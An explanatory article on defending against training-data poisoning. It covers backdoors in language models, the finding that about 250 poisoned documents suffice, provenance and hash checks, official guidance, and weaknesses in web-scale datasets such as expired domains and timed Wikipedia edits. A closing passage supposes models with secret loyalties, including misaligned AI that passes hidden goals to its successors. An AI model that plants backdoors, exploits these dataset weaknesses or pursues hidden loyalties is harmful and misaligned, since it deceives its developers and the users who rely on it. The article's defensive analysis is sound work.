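# Defences against training-data poisoning: human control of data and the detection of poisoned samples

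## What data poisoning is and where a defence can act

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data a machine-learning model learns from. An attacker adds examples to the training data, alters existing ones or changes their labels, which changes what the model does in use. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against a program that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. The problem has become more pressing now that developers train language models on text from the open web, where anybody can publish. Proposed defences range from rules about which sources a developer accepts to mathematical methods that pick out suspect examples or limit the harm they do. The number of published methods makes two questions look more settled than they are: how far these defences amount to people controlling the data, and whether any specific technical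 remedy exists.

### How a few examples can change a model

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a program gives the model an example, measures how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After millions of these steps, the parameters reflect the patterns the examples share. The procedure does not check whether an example is true or who wrote it, so a false example changes the parameters in the same way as a true one.

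*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates the effect of poisoning with road signs. A simple classifier draws a line between pictures of stop signs and pictures of speed-limit signs, and badly placed training examples tilt the line until real stop signs fall on the wrong side. Large neural networks have enough capacity to learn a rare association without disturbing the common ones. If a strange phrase occurs only in an attacker's documents, no clean document counteracts what the model learns about it, however many clean documents there are.

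The attacker's aim affects how easily a developer can detect poisoning. Cinà and colleagues distinguish three aims, and NIST's classification draws on theirs. An attacker who wants general damage tries to make the model fail widely, so that a car's camera, for example, confuses stop signs with speed limit signs everywhere. A targeted attack causes only specific errors, such as misreading the stop sign at one particular junction. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or a pattern. A camera with a backdoor might read stop signs correctly until somebody puts a certain yellow sticker on one. NIST observes that general damage shows up in routine accuracy tests. Targeted errors and backdoors barely change average accuracy, so a poisoned model can pass all the usual tests.

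Poisoned examples can carry wrong labels or correct ones. Suppose an email filter learns from the messages that people mark as junk. Somebody who marks real junk as "not junk" is mislabelling, and a careful reviewer would spot it. A spammer can also send junk padded with long runs of words from ordinary business mail. Recipients correctly mark it as junk, and the filter starts to treat the ordinary words as suspicious. This is clean-label poisoning, in which every altered example still has a label that looks correct to a person. With images, the attacker's changes can be too faint for the eye to notice. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples (examples that an attacker has added or altered). They suit the common situation, though, in which the attacker can supply data and somebody else assigns the labels. Much of the text used to train a language model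 has no labels, so a reviewer can judge only the text itself.

### Who poisons data, and at what stage

Outsiders have the easiest access to training data. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that this data includes personal websites and blog posts, so anyone can write something that a model may later learn from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset. Some attackers may not need to write a new page, because the content at a web address can change after a dataset's compilers have listed it.

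States and political groups also have a motive to poison training data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes research on the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that reportedly tried to get AI models to repeat propaganda. Follow-up work found that popular chatbots cited the network's sites, but these citations are better evidence that the chatbots looked the pages up than that their models had learned from them.

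The distinction between misled search answers and poisoned training data also applies to the protest movement against AI. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, describes a project that gives website owners links to faulty computer code, which they hide in their pages for AI companies' data-collection programs to pick up. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI, created in January 2026, had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its best-known success came in June, when the AI summary in DuckDuckGo's search engine falsely reported that Donald Trump had died of rabies. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the tool had badly combined several web sources, including the activists' inventions. Such an error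 disappears when the search engine stops drawing on the posts, whereas poisoned training data alters the model's parameters, and the change remains after the posts are gone. It is unclear whether the protesters have altered any model in this way, and TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* notes that AI companies filter their data before training. The article considers hospitals and banks more exposed, because their systems often rely on narrower datasets and undergo fewer checks.

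There are fewer suppliers and insiders, but they are better placed to poison a model. Cinà and colleagues point out that a company that hires another firm to train its model may never learn what data that firm used. A company that builds on a downloaded model inherits whatever is in it. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* names insiders as a particular danger to businesses but gives no example. Members of the Poison Fountain project may be both insiders and protesters. An anonymous source told *The Register*, whose report Landymore relays, that they work for major US AI companies.

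Poison can enter a language model at several stages. Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, most of it from the web. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller set of example conversations, to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses dangerous ones. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply these conversations and that attackers could infiltrate the contractors, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this route less. In a further stage, based on human feedback, people compare the model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr showed in 2023 that an attacker could plant a backdoor by corrupting those comparisons.

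A model that keeps learning after its release remains open to poisoning. All three of NIST's real cases are of this kind: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016; Google's Gmail spam filter, which spammers tried to retrain with millions of emails; and VirusTotal, a service for identifying malicious software, where somebody submitted near-copies of a ransomware family so that the service would misclassify it. NIST considers poisoning difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training.

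### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues studied how much control an attacker needs, in a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power, so the total ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double their standard amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions and ran each combination three times, which made 72 models in all.

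The planted behaviour was harmless: a model was supposed to produce gibberish when it met the trigger phrase. An attack counted as successful if it increased perplexity, a number that rises as text becomes less predictable, by 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and by the end of training perplexity had risen by more than 200. Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but this did not protect it.

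For a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, the team used the measure most common in this field. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, here the share of prompts containing the trigger that drew a reply in German. It again followed the number of poisoned samples the model had seen and not their proportion. The same held in fine-tuning, where the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and the success rate hardly moved. (Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable, because some researchers give the model many attempts at each prompt and count one success as enough.)

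The experiments covered a narrow set of behaviours, and Anthropic's account leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. ExecutiveGov's statement that 250 documents suffice for a model "of any size" therefore goes further than the evidence supports. The main caveat is that the study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model goes through afterwards. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and earlier findings on whether backdoors survive fine-tuning and safety training were inconclusive. A year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors planted only in pretraining can survive clean later training in models of up to 4 billion parameters. This makes later training a less reassuring safeguard,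 but the experiment set the poison as a share of the data, from 0.1% down to 0.0005%, so it does not show that a backdoor from a fixed number of poisoned documents would survive in a much larger model.

### Why a fixed count is harder to defend against

Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model in the study, that would be 260 million tokens, some 600 times what the attack needed. If success depended on the share, a larger dataset would itself protect the developer, because doubling the clean text would double the poison the attacker had to write and place. When the attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned samples, the attacker's work stays the same as the dataset grows, while the defender has more text to search and more sources the poison could have come from. This pattern may not hold for all poisoning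 attacks, and for at least one other kind of poison, researchers have found that the outcome depended on the share rather than the number.

Researchers judge a detector by its true positive rate, the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of clean samples it flags by mistake. Even when both rates are good, a detector can flag far more clean documents than poisoned ones if poisoned documents are rare. If all the documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the smallest model's data would hold about 7 million documents and the largest model's about 155 million. An imaginary detector with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would catch nearly all 250 poisoned documents in either dataset. It would also flag about 7,000 clean documents in the small dataset, or about 29 for every poisoned one it caught, and about 155,000 in the large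 dataset, or more than 600 for every poisoned one. A developer could delete all the flagged documents unread and lose little data, but a person trying to establish whether an attack had taken place could not realistically read them all.

However, a defender does not have to catch every poisoned document. A filter that removed 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped the attack, since it would have left 100, which were too few in this experiment. An attacker who expected that filter could plant 625 documents and still have 250 left if it caught the extra ones at the same rate. Filtering of this kind makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

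Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender examines the dataset and the trained model. It adds that attackers' main constraint was always getting their material into a training set, and that the exact number of documents mattered less, since someone with one guaranteed page could make that page longer. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the defender does examine the data and the model, and has a method that can detect a few hundred poisoned documents among millions.

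### Where a defence can act

The earliest defences come before a developer admits any data. People decide which sources to trust and who may change the files, and they record each piece of data's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. NIST recommends access controls and provenance records against targeted poisoning, which it considers notoriously hard to defend against. Cinà and colleagues sort more than 70 published defences into six families, none of which acts this early, because they all start from data or a model that the defender already has.

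Once the dataset is assembled, the defender can search it for suspect samples and remove them before training. These methods rely on poisoned samples differing measurably from the rest. NIST reports that they work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. This is discouraging, because an attack can succeed with about 250 poisoned documents.

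A defender can also change the training so that no small group of examples has much influence. One way is to split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote, so that poison confined to a few parts is outvoted. The defender does not need to know which examples are bad, but has to control the training and accept more computing or sometimes lower accuracy.

The last point at which a defender can act is the finished model. The defender can inspect it for signs of a backdoor, try to reconstruct the trigger, repair the parameters, or screen the inputs that users send. According to NIST, researchers designed most existing methods against backdoors for image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern. An organisation that downloads a model and never sees the training data can use only methods that work on the finished model. A developer that still holds the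 data can also trace the behaviour back to the samples that caused it after an attack comes to light, which NIST calls poison forensics.

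## How much the proposed defences depend on human control

A common claim is that most of these defences amount to people controlling and protecting the data. The US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI come close to this view in *AI Data Security* (2025), written with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. They treat poisoning as a supply-chain problem, which developers can reduce by choosing reliable suppliers and verifying that the models they receive are genuine. They call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" because it is not yet practical to prescribe exact methods. *Development-time threats*, a guide from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, emphasises extra protection for the data, code and settings that developers work with, since attackers can use them to manipulate a model. Some researchers take a similar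 approach. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), a study of poisoning in programs that recognise sounds, proposes cryptographic records and signatures that would let a developer verify where data came from and whether anyone had changed it.

### What counts as human control

Human control here means that people decide which sources to admit, who may change the data, what to remove and whether to release a model. This definition is narrow enough to test the claim that the proposed defences depend on human control. If it covered every decision a person makes, the claim would be trivially true, because somebody also has to choose which detector to run. When a defence relies on human control, its protection depends on how good these decisions are. If a buyer approves a dishonest supplier, the defence has failed, even if all the software worked.

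In a mechanical integrity check, software compares a file with an earlier record of it and reports any change, and the result is the same whoever runs the check. However, the check cannot show that the original file was clean, so it still relies on the judgement of whoever approved that file, and a poisoned file that was approved will pass every time. The agencies recommend, for example, that whoever revises a dataset should sign the new version digitally, but the signature shows only who made the revision, not whether it was harmless.

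Statistical detection uses calculations on the data or the model to check for anything that looks abnormal. It could catch poison in a file that a trusted person had approved. Other algorithms, such as those that combine the votes of several models, limit the damage without identifying any poison. Neither kind counts as human control, although people may have to supply some of what the algorithms need.

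### What official and professional guidance recommends

Four sets of guidance provide a first test. The agencies published their advice on 22 May 2025, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) lists its intended readers as defence contractors, owners of national security systems, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on machine learning and the known defences. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* (2025) gives ten preventive measures for language models. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, still updates *ATLAS* (2020), its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data*, a third-party copy of the relevant ATLAS entry, lists five countermeasures, and the site also reproduces ATLAS's advice on access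 to data.

The table sorts the main measures by what provides the protection.

| Guidance | Decisions by people | Mechanical integrity checks | Statistical detection | Other technical measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Choice of authoritative sources; access rules; certificates from suppliers; review of altered data; audits and risk assessments | Hashes (digital fingerprints of files); digital signatures; permanent records of changes; secure storage | Anomaly detection; filtering of outliers; searches for duplicates; monitoring of inputs and outputs | Groups of models that vote; extra clean data; acceptance only of material that many websites share |
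| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Access rules; application designs that treat the model as untrusted | Hashes for web downloads; provenance and integrity records | Removal of suspect samples; reconstruction of triggers; inspection of models; tracing of poison after an attack | Groups of models that vote; training methods that resist poison; certified defences; repair of the model |
| OWASP | Vetting of data vendors; choice of data for each use; attack exercises by testers | Records of data origins; version control for datasets; technical barriers around unverified sources | Anomaly detection; alarm thresholds for training error and outputs | Federated learning; separate storage of users' data; answers that draw on retrieved documents |
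| MITRE ATLAS, as copied by PromptRiskDB | Limits on publishing data and models; access rules; evaluation of the model | List of the model's components; dataset provenance | Detection and removal of poisoned data | None |

Statistical detection appears in every row, so even the official advice does not rely on human control alone, but it plays a small part outside the NIST document. The agencies begin with ten general practices: choosing reliable sources and recording provenance, checking integrity, signing revisions, using trusted computing infrastructure, controlling access, encrypting data, storing it securely, protecting privacy, deleting data safely and reassessing risks. None of these involves searching the data for poison. Anomaly detection comes later, among the remedies for maliciously modified data. Two of OWASP's ten measures and one of the five ATLAS countermeasures include statistical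 detection.

Some measures could go in more than one column. Software can keep a list of a model's components, but the list helps only if somebody reads it and recognises an untrustworthy supplier. The labels in the ATLAS copy do not settle such cases. PromptRiskDB labels the component list "policy" and dataset provenance "technical", although the list can include the provenance records. It also labels *Sanitize Training Data* "technical", yet that entry includes a content policy, and people have to decide what the policy excludes.

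The agencies emphasise suppliers and access partly because they wrote mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, many of which buy models trained by other companies. They advise these buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset or model is free of known compromised data. The certificate has limited value because it covers only known compromised data, so a supplier could honestly issue one for a model with an undiscovered backdoor.

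The agencies also acknowledge limits to human control. They suggest that sites such as Wikipedia hold edits long enough for review before releasing a copy of their text, but add that this relies on trusted curators who can detect malicious edits. Subtle changes can look valid to a human reviewer and still affect a model. Pages collected directly from the open web have no such curators, and the agencies consider individual judgements about which sites to trust insufficient. They recommend an automatic rule, such as accepting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. They advise organisations that lack the resources for proper checks not to use web-crawled data until there are better ways to establish trust.

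Some of the technical advice is weaker than the advice on suppliers. The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber a small quantity of poisoned data, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that this may do little against some backdoors. The agencies also suggest that gradual changes in a model's performance probably reflect ordinary changes in its input data, while abrupt changes are more likely to indicate an attack. However, a backdoor that leaves average accuracy intact would cause neither kind of change until someone used the trigger.

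OWASP's inclusion of federated learning is also questionable. In federated learning, many participants train a model on their own data and a server combines their results. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have designed most attacks that tamper directly with a model for this arrangement, in which a compromised participant can send the server malicious updates. Researchers have developed ways for the server to exclude such updates, but determined attackers can get around these defences. Federated learning can keep private data where it is, but a developer who adopts it to protect against poisoning exposes the model to this additional kind of attack.

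NIST's taxonomy gives the least support to the claim that the defences depend on human control. It describes four main classes of defence against backdoors, all of them algorithmic: removing suspect training data, reconstructing triggers, inspecting and repairing models, and certified defences, which come with a proof that poisoning up to a stated size cannot change a stated result. Access controls and provenance records have a larger place in its advice on targeted poisoning, which is particularly difficult to defend against. For models that generate text or images, the taxonomy warns that poison in a large body of training data may be very hard to detect. It recommends that developers check web downloads against published hashes and design applications so that a poisoned model can do less harm.

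### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act also combines control over data with technical defences, in Articles 10 and 15(5). These articles apply to high-risk systems, including AI for recruitment and law enforcement and safety components of certain regulated products. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose language models, so these articles do not cover such a model merely because it is large or widely used.

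Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to have suitable practices for managing their training, validation and test data. These practices must cover how they collected the data, where it came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and what gaps it has. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The article does not mention poisoning, and much of it deals with bias, but a developer who complied with it would have some of the records needed to investigate a suspicious source.

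Article 15(5) specifically mentions data poisoning. High-risk systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. Careful selection of sources would count towards prevention, but a developer also has to consider how to detect and respond to an attack. The article does not specify a method, and because it requires these measures only "where appropriate", how much a particular system needs is open to dispute.

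These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It deferred the duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

### What research surveys contain

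Surveys of the research literature concentrate on algorithms. Cinà and colleagues sort the defences into six families, all of them algorithmic. Training-data sanitisation and robust training act before or during training. Model inspection, trigger reconstruction and model sanitisation (removing a backdoor from the parameters) work on the finished model, and test-data sanitisation screens its inputs. On this evidence the claim is false, because researchers have proposed more than 70 defences that do not simply leave the decision to people.

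All of these defences come from computer vision, however, so the survey provides little evidence of how many would work on a language model's training text. A survey also counts what researchers publish, and a new algorithm is a more natural subject for a paper than a rule about who may edit a dataset. Many published variants of a method do not necessarily provide more protection than one well-run access-control system.

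A more recent survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), has the same technical emphasis. It sorts attacks into four groups by whether they start from data or a model and which of the two they affect. Data poisoning is in the group that uses data to affect a model, along with harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety rules. None of the groups depends on who controls the data. The survey lists technical methods for protecting data against decryption and the removal of ownership marks, such as stronger encryption and more durable watermarks, and mentions ordinary security practice only as a complement to them.

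The claim therefore holds for most of the advice addressed to organisations but not for the research literature. NIST's document is official but belongs with the research on this point, because it was written to review the known methods. A security agency has to recommend steps that many organisations can take now, whereas a researcher can publish a method that works only on a particular kind of model or against a particular kind of trigger. The difference therefore does not show how well the algorithms work.

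### Where the algorithms still need people

Many of the algorithms need a small amount of data that people have judged to be reliable, because people cannot check all the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early method that adds a sample to the training data and excludes it if the model's accuracy then falls. The defender can measure accuracy only on examples whose correct labels are known. If an attacker has corrupted those examples as well, the method may keep poison and reject good data. Other methods compare the rest of the data with a trusted reference set, a small set of examples believed to be clean. Repairing a model by further training also requires clean data.

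People may also have to interpret the results. A detector usually gives each sample a score, and the developer has to choose the score above which a sample counts as suspect. A lower threshold removes more poison but also more clean data. The developer can let software delete everything above the threshold without further judgement, or ask a reviewer to examine those samples. If web content has changed since a curator listed it, the NSA, CISA and FBI say the curator should either remove it from the list or flag it for further review.

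Not every defence depends on people in this way. Vassilev and colleagues credit Cretu and co-authors with the first procedure for cleaning unlabelled data. It trained several models on different subsets of the data and took a majority vote among them. This works without anyone identifying clean examples in advance, provided the poison has not spread to most of the subsets. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single example can affect the result, does not need anyone to judge the examples either, although the developer still has to decide how much accuracy to give up for the protection.

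## Controlling where training data comes from

Software companies have long protected their code by limiting who can change it and recording the changes, and security agencies recommend the same measures for training data. However, the compilers of the largest public datasets made little use of these measures until researchers showed in 2023 that an outsider could have bought control of thousands of images in some of these datasets for $60.

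### From approving a source to keeping old versions

A developer first needs a list of acceptable sources, such as suppliers, websites and existing datasets. A hospital that trains a model on its own scans can check every source, but a developer that trains on a crawl of the open web can't. In practice, that developer approves the crawl as a whole, including pages that nobody involved has read.

The developer then restricts who can change the data, since few of the people who need to read a dataset also need to write to it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, who sabotaged its internal models. An employee with permission to edit the training data could do similar damage. Access rules cannot stop people who need that permission for their work, but they leave fewer people to investigate if someone tampers with the data.

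People who have permission to contribute data can sign what they contribute. Each contributor holds a private key, a secret number that software uses to compute a signature for a particular file. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the private key signed that file, and the check fails if somebody alters the file on its way to the developer. Gan and Ghodsi use Sigstore, an existing system for signing software, which ties each signature to a person's login identity and records it in a log that others can inspect.

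A provenance record then covers each later step, such as filtering, cropping or relabelling, and includes who carried it out. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) observe that the usual tools for logging training runs typically keep unauthenticated records. An intruder who could edit such a log could hide a change to the data. In *Atlas*, their framework from Intel Labs (unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name), every step produces a signed record, and a verifier compares these records with a description of what should have happened. The comparison would reveal an unauthorised operator, a missing step or a step out of order.

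Finally, the developer keeps old versions of the data. Spoczynski and colleagues describe LakeFS, a system that tracks changes to stored data much as programmers track changes to code, so a training run can refer to a specific version. If the developer discovers poisoned data, they can compare versions to find when it entered and retrain from an earlier, clean version.

### One image from curation to download

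Most of these records depend on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, for example, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel in an image gives an entirely different one. With a good hash function, constructing another file with the same hash is extremely difficult.

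Older hash functions are adequate for detecting accidental corruption but may miss deliberate tampering. Wikimedia's *testwikidatawiki dump progress on 20240501* (2024), a status page for one data release, provides hashes from two of these functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so that users can detect corrupted downloads. *Trainwreck* (2023) recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 to guard against deliberate attacks, because an attacker may be able to pad a poisoned file until its MD5 hash matches the original's.

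A curator compiling a dataset of captioned pictures can download each picture, record its web address, caption and hash in an index, and then delete the picture. Storing hundreds of millions of pictures is expensive, and republishing them raises copyright and privacy problems. LAION, a non-profit that publishes some of the largest image datasets, describes a similar procedure in *Questions, answered*, which says that it discarded the pictures after processing them. Its datasets are lists of addresses and captions, so researchers have to download the images again with a program such as img2dataset.

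Two years later, a developer downloads the heron photograph. The program computes the hash of the file it receives from the address and compares it with the hash in the index. If they match, the developer has the same picture that the curator saw. If the birdwatcher has let the website lapse and its new owner supplies a different picture, the hashes differ and the program discards the file. It also discards the file if the birdwatcher has merely resized the photograph. If the photograph was already poisoned when the curator found it, the hashes match and the program keeps the poisoned file.

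The check in this example covers only the picture. If somebody changed the caption in the index from "heron" to "stork", the sample would still pass. *Poisoned Acoustics* instead hashes each sample's identifier, label and files together. Software then builds a Merkle tree by combining these hashes in pairs, hashing each pair, and repeating until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any label changes the root, so the training program can recompute the root before loading any data and stop if it differs from the recorded value. To verify one sample, the program needs only the hashes that link it to the root, about 30 for a dataset of a billion samples. The developer can also publish the root in an append-only log, where people can add entries but not rewrite old ones. If an intruder replaced both the data and the developer's own copy of the root, comparing the new root with the log would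 still reveal the change.

These checks take time, which discourages developers from repeating them. Gan and Ghodsi report that a conventional method took up to 26 seconds to hash a model with 1.6 billion parameters, because it processes the file in sequence. They used graphics processors, which can compute many parts of a Merkle tree at once, and checked datasets up to 180 times faster than a conventional baseline. At that speed, a developer can check the data every time it enters the processor's memory and not only when it first arrives, which would detect any changes an insider made to the stored copy in between. They also attach a hash to each sample, because training programs shuffle data from different suppliers into the same batch.

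### Two weaknesses in web-scale datasets

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that an attacker could get material into a training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested that assumption on datasets in current use and found two weaknesses.

The first is that web content can change after curation, as in the heron example. The team examined ten datasets that consist of web addresses, three for images of faces, mostly of celebrities, and seven for images paired with captions. In 2022, they looked up every website in the datasets to see which domain names had expired and were for sale. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control over at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset. In the table, "hashes" means cryptographic hashes of the images.

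| Dataset and year of release | Images (millions) | Share on expired domains | Minimum share available for $1,000 | Hashes when studied | SHA-256 hashes added by 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | Yes | Already had hashes |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | Yes | Already had hashes |
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | No | No |
| CC-3M (2018) | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | No | Yes |
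| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | No | Yes |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | No | Yes, as an option |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | No | No |
| LAION-1B-nolang (2022) | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | No | Yes |
| LAION-2B-multi (2022) | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | No | Yes |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | No | Yes |

In LAION-400M, 0.01% of the dataset is about 40,000 images. The researchers replaced 1,000 images for each target in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the chosen picture for 60% of the targets. They did not poison any public data. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their website domains have expired, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have bought control over 0.1% of its images.

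People were still downloading all of these datasets. The team bought some of the expired domains, recorded requests for the missing images, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. The team also searched CC-3M and LAION-400M for signs that anyone had already exploited the weakness and found none.

Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a SHA-256 hash for every image and having the download program discard any file that does not match. This defence depends on the maintainer being honest and nobody having tampered with the index.

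The second weakness affects datasets built from copies of a changing website taken at predictable times. Wikipedia's volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is present when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. The study estimated that an attacker could use this weakness to manipulate up to 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers consider such high rates unlikely in practice because Wikipedia can block accounts and limit how fast they edit.

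A hash would not help here, because the poisoned text is already in the official copy. The researchers propose two changes to the timing of the copy. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours. Since reviewers took about 2.5 hours on average to deal with vandalism, this would protect about 90% of articles from a malicious edit, provided the attacker could not keep restoring it. Wikipedia could also allow a delay for review, as the security agencies later recommended, and apply trusted moderators' corrections to the copy during that time. On English Wikipedia, lengthening the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither change would stop an attacker who chose neglected articles.

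The paper's reviewers objected that the attack exposed no fundamental flaw, because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. Both points are fair. The cryptography was already available, and the study's contribution was to show that hardly anyone used it.

### What dataset maintainers have done since

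The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six datasets gained hashes. They also added an option to img2dataset, which accounted for about 75% of the requests they recorded, that lets users check each image as it arrives. Hashes help only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset included a check, and PubFig's users had to run it separately.

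Not all newer datasets include image hashes. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images whose index includes a SHA-256 hash for each image, labelled as a safeguard against data poisoning. The hash is necessary because, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains, the release contains web addresses rather than images, so every user has to download the images again. Three other datasets released in 2023, after Carlini and colleagues had first published their findings, had no image hashes.

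The problem is simpler when a host stores the data itself. In a discussion on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, a user asked for a way to verify a large download (jwkirchenbauer, in *File checksums*). A staff member replied that the site's storage system names each large file after its SHA-256 hash, so users can already check every file. This check protects users against changes during the download but not against a poisoned upload.

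Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the timing weakness before the paper came out. It has since deprecated its old XML copies and directs users to a newer export format. The change of format does not show whether Wikimedia has adopted either proposed defence.

### What a matching hash does not establish

Hash checks reject harmless changes to images as well as malicious ones, so enforcing them can discard much of a dataset. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 images of CC-3M with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites had changed the other 1.8 million, in many cases probably by resizing or compressing them. A developer who enforced the check would lose two thirds of the dataset to protect against an attack that the researchers had found no trace of. After the researchers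 warned them, LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because, by the researchers' account, many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

Perceptual hashes would keep more of the data because they stay the same, or nearly so, when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M includes such hashes. However, an attacker can design a poisoned image to have the same perceptual hash as the original, so they offer little protection against deliberate tampering. Hashing text is also difficult because passages with the same meaning have quite different hashes if their wording differs slightly (*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, 2026).

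A more basic limit is that a matching hash does not show that the original was clean. CC-3M's curators had seen the original pictures, so there was an earlier version to restore. Carlini and colleagues note that Common Crawl, a vast public archive of web pages, has no such trusted version. If an attacker published the 250 poisoned documents from Souly and colleagues' experiment before a crawl, the crawl would record them and every later hash check would pass.

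Approved contributors can also be malicious. A contractor who writes poisoned example conversations can sign them with a valid key, and the records will correctly show that they came from an approved source. Spoczynski and colleagues list dataset and model producers as possible attackers, and warn that they may leave out or misdescribe what went into a product. Their framework also requires trust in the services that keep the records and the people who verify them.

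Signatures are still useful in this case, because once one of the contractor's conversations turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find and remove everything else the contractor signed. Without signatures, the developer would have to search the whole dataset.

### A tamper-proof record of all training data

The most ambitious version of these controls would cover everything that enters a model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026), a self-described rough note, proposes this as a defence against secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty pursues a hidden goal, such as advancing one person's interests, either all the time or only after it receives a password. The attacker might be a foreign state, an employee or a misaligned AI system. According to the note, these attacks could be catastrophic only once AI systems can do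 AI research as well as human experts, because a disloyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors.

The proposal asks AI companies to prevent anyone from swapping a widely used model for an altered one, audit each model after training, and keep a tamper-proof record of all the data that goes into it. The record would stop an attacker from slipping in data that bypassed the company's checks. The company could filter the recorded data before training, or keep all of it for the audit. Auditors who noticed a strange behaviour could then look for the examples that caused it.

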